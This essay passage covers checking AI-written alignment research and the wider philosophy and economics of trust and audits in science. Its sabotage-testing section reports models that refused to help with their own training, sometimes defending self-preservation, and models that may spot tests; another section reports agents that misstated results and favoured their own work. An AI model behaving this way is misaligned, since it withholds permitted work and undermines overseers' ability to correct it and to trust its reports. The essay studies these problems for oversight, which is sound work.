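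Human researchers share assumptions, but AI agents may also share training data and the model itself. Agents can produce papers so quickly that nobody has time to work out which ones depend on each other. A company could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He distinguishes experiments on models from conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a very capable model is safe. He thinks people can check the experiments roughly as well as they check other empirical science. Automated experiments could then help people check the conceptual work, for example by showing when good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

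The August study supports the first part of Carlsmith's case, since agents made measurable progress under rules that blocked much of the earlier gaming. The second part has less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues object that without some way of judging performance on a hard task, nobody can confirm that good behaviour carries over to it.

To make progress on this, they also suggest giving non-experts questions that only experts can answer, then seeing which methods of AI assistance bring them closest to the experts' answers. Researchers could also use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that they know the outcome but the training data doesn't include it. Success would be evidence for Carlsmith's view, although it would not show that the methods work on questions no human expert can settle.

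Bowkis and colleagues predict that AI errors will be harder to spot, but they accept that many current errors are easy to catch. Research by AI systems is also easier to check in some ways. Wen and colleagues note that agents record their failed attempts by default, while human scientists usually publish only what worked. A company can also restart an agent from a saved point to see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

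### Testing models for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute has also looked for deliberate sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They placed each model in a simulated AI company and asked it to help with research on another model or on itself.

In one kind of task, the model had to prepare training data that would make an AI system less inclined to protect itself. A model biased against this aim could quietly do a poor job. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the model was working on itself, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

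The Institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, but people who read a sample of these judged every one a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping, and sometimes that a model should not take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for the Institute's own study.

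An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher knows the work has not been done. But if a company relies on models for its safety research, frequent refusals could give the models some influence over which research gets done on them.

The finding of no sabotage has several limits. The grader had no confirmed case to learn from, so it may have missed subtle sabotage. Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also played the user and the computer system in every simulation. A model that sabotaged one task in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of completing 300 tests without sabotage, and one that sabotaged tasks only when it was sure it wasn't being tested might never be caught.

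Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. On ordinary programming tasks, the best of them distinguished the Institute's simulations from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did considerably better on the sabotage scenarios, which they often recognised by the sensitive subject matter. Without any prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason at length first. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 did not mention the possibility, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, because the Institute could not read its reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

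### A model as its own reviewer

Since people can't read everything AI agents write, companies are tempted to have models review it. The agents' reports do need review. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open scientific problems and examined the 135 papers they wrote. Only 21 passed all the integrity checks. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Of the 15 papers by the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, 11 passed.

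These counts may themselves contain errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that such findings come almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. It reports no known earlier study that compared their verdicts, claim by claim, with judgments from people who had not seen the verdicts.

A model is an especially poor reviewer of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this bias could approve its own weak draft and reject a human colleague's improvements to it.

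Suppose a model writes 100 reports, of which 20 contain a serious error. An independent reviewer who catches 16 of the bad reports and passes all the good ones approves 84 reports, about 5% of them wrong. If the model reviews the reports itself and catches only four bad ones, because it makes the same mistakes when reviewing as when writing, it approves 96 reports, about 17% of them wrong. Asking it to review them again would probably help little. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but the two models could still have some in common if both companies trained on similar text.

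Companies can measure how well an AI reviewer works by planting errors for it to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) altered 25 claims in AI-written research to make the results look better, then asked AI auditors to find them. The auditors were more accurate when they worked from the research agent's structured record of each step than when they worked from the records of two other systems.

### Results to accept from an untrusted AI author

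Readers can already accept some results from an AI system they do not trust, as long as someone else controls the check.

| Result | Can readers accept it now? | What they still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Yes | Whether the formal statement matches the announced theorem |
| A calculation | Yes, once someone else has rerun it | The data and assumptions that went into it |
| A training method with a high score | Yes, as a claim about that score, if someone else ran a test the agent could not see or influence | Side effects, and whether the test reflects real use |
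| An agent's report on its own experiment | Only after someone has compared it with the code and records, or repeated the experiment | Whether the experiment supports the conclusion |
| A model's approval of its own work | No | The work itself |
| A judgement that a new model is safe | No | Every important assumption behind it, for which nobody yet has a reliable method |

Checking a model's claim that its successor is safe is a different problem from catching a faulty proof or a gamed score, because no test can expose every false claim of this kind before people rely on it. Outside evaluators can examine the evidence and may find serious mistakes, but they have to make many of the same difficult judgements as the model did.

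An untrusted model can still be a useful critic. If it reports that a number in a paper differs from the number in the experiment's records, a person can check by comparing the two. But a report that it found no errors gives the person nothing specific to check, so accepting it requires trusting the model.

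## What does checking cost, and where does trust remain?

John Carlisle, the editor who looked for false data in medical trials, spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet. A researcher who examined the data behind 50 earlier papers as carefully would need 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. If each of those papers relied on 50 others, checking those as well would take about 30 years. Nobody does this, so researchers rely on somebody's word for most of what they use, however good the available checks are. Philosophers disagree about whether this has to involve trust in other people's honesty.

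### Why refusing to defer makes beliefs worse

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people become less rational when they follow the ideal, held by many philosophers, of thinking for themselves. He called this ideal romantic. Someone who refused to defer to any expert would have to rely on her own opinions, most of which would be "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". If she asked other doctors whether her cardiologist was any good, she would be depending on those doctors. She could object to his diagnosis, but only someone with his training could tell whether her objections were sound.

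According to Hardwig, the patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis because she has good reason to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons for it. He denied that her reasons are evidence for the diagnosis, arguing that the case for it gets no stronger when she learns that the cardiologist made it. Under Bayes' rule, her reasons would count as evidence, because experts believe true claims more often than false ones. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that her reasons depend on the cardiologist's, so a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

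Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, about short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 promising events to find the 47 they wanted. William Bugg, a coauthor, told Hardwig that no single university could have done the experiment. Many coauthors of such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. A physicist who tried to repeat the work alone would finish long after other teams had made the result obsolete.

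In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig concluded that the trustworthiness of a research community's members, meaning both their honesty and their competence, is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this the necessary trust view and reports that most philosophers who study the subject accept some version of it. Its supporters know that institutions check research, but reply that scientists then have to trust the checkers, which is the regress of checkers again.

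Hardwig showed that people must accept claims without seeing the evidence, but someone else can still check it. An outsider could have audited one of the physics groups, much as officials audit an election, by repeating a few hundred of its measurements chosen at random. She would have needed the right skills, and the other authors would have had to trust her instead of the group that made the measurements.

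Hardwig allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert she thinks is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He observed that such suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument and will catch a cheat. She has to judge the expert's character because she cannot judge his work. An outside check can give her some of the protection his peers already have.

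### Relying on a hitter who usually misses

The philosopher Edouard Machery agrees that science is cooperative but denies that it needs trust. In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) says that a scientist who trusts a colleague assumes that she has good reasons for what she reports, while a scientist who merely relies on her assumes only that she is able to give well-founded reports and is trying to. He compares this to baseball. Ty Cobb, one of the greatest hitters, averaged 366 hits in 1,000 attempts, so no manager should have bet at even odds that he would get a hit, but any manager would have put him on the team.

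A lost hiker can rely on a stranger in the same way. If he says he isn't sure but thinks she should go left, she may go left and ask the next person she meets. Suppose she must choose one of two paths, and each passer-by has a 70% chance of being right. If three of them independently say "left", she can be about 93% confident that left is correct. Unreliable sources can therefore support a reliable conclusion if their mistakes are independent and they want to help.

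However, Machery's definition of reliance still requires good intentions, in the sense that the people relied on must be trying to get the answer right, even if they do so out of self-interest. A worst-case author is trying to get a false answer accepted. Baseball had the same problem in 1919, when gamblers paid members of the Chicago White Sox to lose the World Series. A manager who chose his team by batting averages would have chosen the players who had taken the money.

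Machery discusses a senior scientist who stopped looking at a junior colleague's original data after his exciting early results, and later discovered that he had invented his data. Machery says she should keep relying on collaborators, but choose them by genuine signs of competence and good intentions. A capable forger can produce those signs, as Toner-Rodgers apparently did. Following Machery's slogan, "Rely on, and verify", is better protection. He notes that the collaborators of known fraudsters had rarely checked the data they received.

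Verification can also create the motive for accurate reporting that collaborators rely on. A scientist who expects a colleague to inspect her instrument files has a selfish reason to report their contents accurately, whatever her character. Machery is therefore right that collaborators don't need to trust each other's goodwill, but only if someone is likely to catch a cheat.

### Honesty by default

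Susann Wagenknecht observed and interviewed researchers at a Danish university in 2010 and 2011. She found that they trusted colleagues whose work they could not fully judge, but not blindly. They asked a colleague to explain a result and noticed how well he handled further questions. They compared his answers with what they already knew, sought second opinions and sometimes watched him work. Trust grew slowly as people worked together.

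These methods mostly test whether a colleague knows his subject. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, argues that scientists look for evidence of competence but assume honesty until they have a reason to doubt it. She thinks they are right to assume it, because evidence about character is always incomplete, since character concerns how a person would behave in many situations, and because it is morally wrong to suspect a colleague without grounds.

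A skilled forger should do well in such a group, since he knows how his experiment would have gone and can answer questions about it fluently. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* describes misconduct cases, collected by the philosopher Hanne Andersen, in which senior scientists trusted junior colleagues who had apparently fabricated data. The researchers Wagenknecht studied worked well together, so her study provides little evidence about what happens when a group member cheats.

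Rolin's moral argument is a good reason not to single people out for checking. It is a weaker objection to a rule that everyone in a laboratory shows raw data to another member each month, because such a rule doesn't imply suspicion of any particular person.

In *In Trust We Trust*, Neil Levy (2022) defends default trust on practical grounds. He points out that scientists who spend time verifying old work have less time to build on it. He considers two deceptions. In 2017 and 2018, three authors submitted 20 hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies, and the journals accepted seven before the hoax ended. In 2020, the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of Covid, then admitted inventing the professor. Levy thinks the people she deceived had behaved responsibly. He argues that academics should keep taking each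 other at their word until fraud is so widespread that trust does more harm than good. He also fears that extra suspicion would fall mainly on people who already struggle to be believed.

Levy is probably right about how individuals should read one another's work, but some checks take institutions much less work than others. The hoax ended early because a journal and some reporters tried to confirm the identity of one supposed author. A journal could do that for every submission in minutes, but it could not repeat every author's research. Checking everyone's identity would also keep the burden from falling mainly on those whom editors happened to doubt.

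Trust in Hardwig's sense also requires someone who can take responsibility. Koskinen explains that people can be betrayed by a colleague but only disappointed when an instrument fails. Scientists could use instruments they did not understand because somebody else understood them and would answer for the results. Many AI tools produce results in ways that no one fully understands, so Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of science that depends on such tools. The problem is least serious when people can check the output. A mathematician who uses a formal proof by an AI model still depends on the proof's trusted base, but does not need to know how the model found the proof.

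### When control backfires

Checks can also reduce the goodwill of the people being checked. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with a game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

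Many agents gave more than that, but gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. The experiment used three minimums, each with different players. The table gives the approximate averages.

| Minimum available to the principal | Points given when free | Points given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 |

A minimum of 5 or 10 did more harm than good, because it drew only a little more from selfish agents and discouraged generous ones. A minimum of 20 drew enough from selfish agents to make up for this. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

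FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication and records its outcome as mixed. In that replication, *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the two weaker versions of the game four times with 476 people. They again found that control made some agents less generous, but the loss was usually too small to make control a mistake. In a further version, they paid everyone a flat fee, so the points were worth nothing, and the hidden costs then outweighed the benefits. People may therefore object to control more strongly when objecting costs them no money.

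The harm from control also depends on how it is applied. In another experiment, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. Other experiments suggest that people resent control less when it doesn't single out one person, or when it protects something the principal already owns. The economist Bruno Frey proposed that monitoring does the most damage in close personal relationships, which would make it riskier in a small laboratory than between a regulator and a factory.

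Field experiments have found large benefits from checks. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken reported a trial in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told some villages that government auditors would certainly examine their projects; the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials had cost. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little over a quarter of the total. But officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to relatives. In Gujarat, the new rules for pollution auditors made false reports much rarer. At the journal *Anaesthesia*, several authors reported errors in their own papers once editors asked everyone for data.

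These results are consistent with the laboratory game, where the agents made no checkable claims and so had no chance to lie. Everything they gave beyond the minimum was voluntary. Many of the Gujarat auditors were already inventing readings, so the researchers had little goodwill to lose. The new rules also applied to every auditor in the system, and the backchecks were hard to evade. No single experiment has varied all these conditions, but together the results suggest that checks work worst when they are weak, target particular people, and apply to work that depends on unmeasured effort.

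Research depends on effort that nobody checks. A careful scientist may repeat a measurement without being asked, and no inspector would notice if she stopped. A university that wants to prevent fraud without discouraging her should ask everyone for the records that would expose invented data, and avoid prescribing how many hours each person spends at the bench.

### Audits that become ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that Britain had seen an "audit explosion". From the 1980s, governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and when an audit failed to prevent a scandal, politicians usually demanded more auditing. The auditors could seldom judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examined each organisation's own system for controlling quality. A hospital with well-documented procedures could therefore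 pass regardless of how skilled its surgeons were. Staff might change what they showed the auditors but not how they worked, or they might reorganise their work around whatever was easiest to audit.

Some checks on research and business can reveal little about the work being checked. Many psychologists departed from their preregistered plans, and readers who saw only that a plan existed would not have known. American audit firms used to review one another, but those reviews apparently revealed little about quality. The White House accord on AI relies heavily on internal controls, so it could produce a lot of paperwork about safety but little evidence of it.

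Power's argument is more useful for identifying empty audits than for rejecting auditing altogether. An auditor in Gujarat who invented readings would have failed a backcheck even with perfect paperwork. An organisation can use planted tests to find out whether its own audits have become a ritual.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill worried more about audits that people take seriously. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that regulators choose indicators because they are easy to measure, and that professionals then have to work to meet the indicators instead of serving their patients or pupils. She compared this to pulling up plants too often to check how their roots are growing.

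In England, for example, the government required ambulance crews to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that some services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the limit and very few just outside it. The Gujarat auditors' reported readings showed the same pattern.

There is evidence that targets do not always distort the work they measure. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England, which had set strict targets for hospital waiting times, with other parts of the United Kingdom. Waiting times fell in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected other care to achieve this. They could examine only aspects of care for which there were data, so they could not rule out harm to unrecorded aspects.

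O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but in a form she called "intelligent accountability", in which independent people who understand the work judge it and report what they find. She wanted to help the public place its trust well, and saw no value in simply increasing trust. Such judges cost more than a table of indicators, and in a small field they may be friends or rivals of the people they assess. A backcheck by someone outside the field would help here too, at least for the parts that can be measured again.

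### Reasons that outsiders can follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen identified another drawback in his paper *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Suppose a public body requires its experts to justify each decision with reasons that any citizen can understand. An expert may have noticed something that takes years of training to see. She can make up a simpler reason, which deceives the public, or she can make only decisions that she can justify simply, which wastes her training. O'Neill had warned about the deception, and Nguyen added that the requirement can also narrow the expert's work.

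A grant officer might think an odd proposal from an unknown mathematician is the best she has read in years. But if she has to defend her choice by counting publications and citations, she will probably fund someone else. She may eventually stop looking for odd proposals, and nobody outside the office will know what it has missed.

Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and an official who favours his friends can also claim to see what others cannot. He therefore describes a trade-off rather than recommending that the public simply trust experts. Sometimes people can avoid much of this trade-off by checking an expert's results instead of her reasons. The colour-blind man with two balls never asked the prover to describe red, which would have taught him little. A hospital can compare a radiologist's diagnoses with later biopsies even if she can't explain what she saw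 in the scans.

This works well for a radiologist who makes thousands of diagnoses and learns within weeks whether they were right. It does not help much with the grant officer, because the value of a mathematical idea may become clear only decades later. Other mathematicians could assess her reasons confidentially, without making her translate them for the public. The public would then have to trust the mathematicians, and would have better grounds for that trust if someone other than the grant officer had chosen them.

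### How much to check

All these costs belong in the decision about whether to make a check. A check is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its full cost, including the fee, the time, any honest work it delays or wrongly rejects, and any loss of goodwill. The harm prevented is:

chance the claim is false × chance the check catches it × loss that nobody could undo later

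Suppose a university department is deciding whether to telephone every company whose data its students use. Each call takes $300 of staff time. The department estimates that 1% of the students have invented their data and that a call would expose 90% of them. An invented study would do $200,000 of harm, mostly by wasting other people's work, but the department could undo $80,000 of this by retracting the study later. For each student, a call can be expected to prevent:

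0.01 × 0.9 × $120,000 = $1,080

A company's lawyers may also fail to find a genuine agreement. If this happens to 1% of honest students and costs $5,000 to resolve each time, it adds about $50 to the cost of a call. The department still gains about $730 per student on balance. It should make the calls unless it believes fewer than about one student in 300 invents data.

The answer changes with the assumptions:

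- If a retraction could undo all but $10,000 of the harm, a call would prevent only $90 and would not be worth making.
- If the department used telephone numbers that the students had supplied, a prepared forger could have a friend answer. If a call then exposed only 10% of forgers, it would prevent $120 of harm, which is also less than it costs.
- If the department replaced the 1% with its impression of each student, it would skip the call for the most convincing ones, including any talented forgers. It should use a rate for everyone in the same position, and raise it when a lie would be unusually profitable.

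Some checks cost too much to apply to everyone. If repeating a student's whole analysis from the original records cost $5,000, checking every student would not be worthwhile, since even a perfect check could prevent no more than $1,200 of harm per student. But the department could check one student in ten at random, for an average of $500 per student. If a forger who was caught would lose more than nine times what he stood to gain, a one in ten chance of being caught would make forgery not worth the risk. The department might then prevent most of the fraud, including by students it never checked. Random checks will not deter someone who expects to escape punishment, or who made an honest mistake.

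The same reasoning gives a rough policy for other decisions:

| Situation | Policy |
|---|---|
| The loss would be small or easy to undo, and the author has little to gain by lying | Accept the claim, and check if something looks wrong |
| The loss would be substantial and a good check is cheap | Check everyone |
| The loss would be substantial and a good check is expensive | Check a random sample, with serious penalties for deceit |
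| The loss would be huge and permanent, and a sound check exists | Have an independent checker carry it out before anyone acts |
| The loss would be huge and permanent, and no sound check exists | Wait, or act on a scale small enough to reverse |

Levy's default trust fits the first row, which covers most of what people tell one another. High stakes can justify checking even when deceit is very unlikely. If a false safety claim could cause $10 billion of permanent damage, a one in 10,000 chance that it is false means an expected loss of $1 million. That is roughly the starting price of a moderate audit of an AI company. An audit that would catch half of such claims would be worth up to $500,000. These sums depend on the estimate of one in 10,000, and for a new technology nobody may know whether the true probability is a hundred times higher.

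When no reliable check exists, putting more resources into a weak one may make people more confident without making the result more accurate. A company that cannot tell whether a new model is safe can limit what the model controls and keep a way to shut it down, so that a wrong judgement does less damage. If the company cannot limit the damage in advance and goes ahead anyway, everyone affected has to trust its judgement, including people who had no say in the decision.
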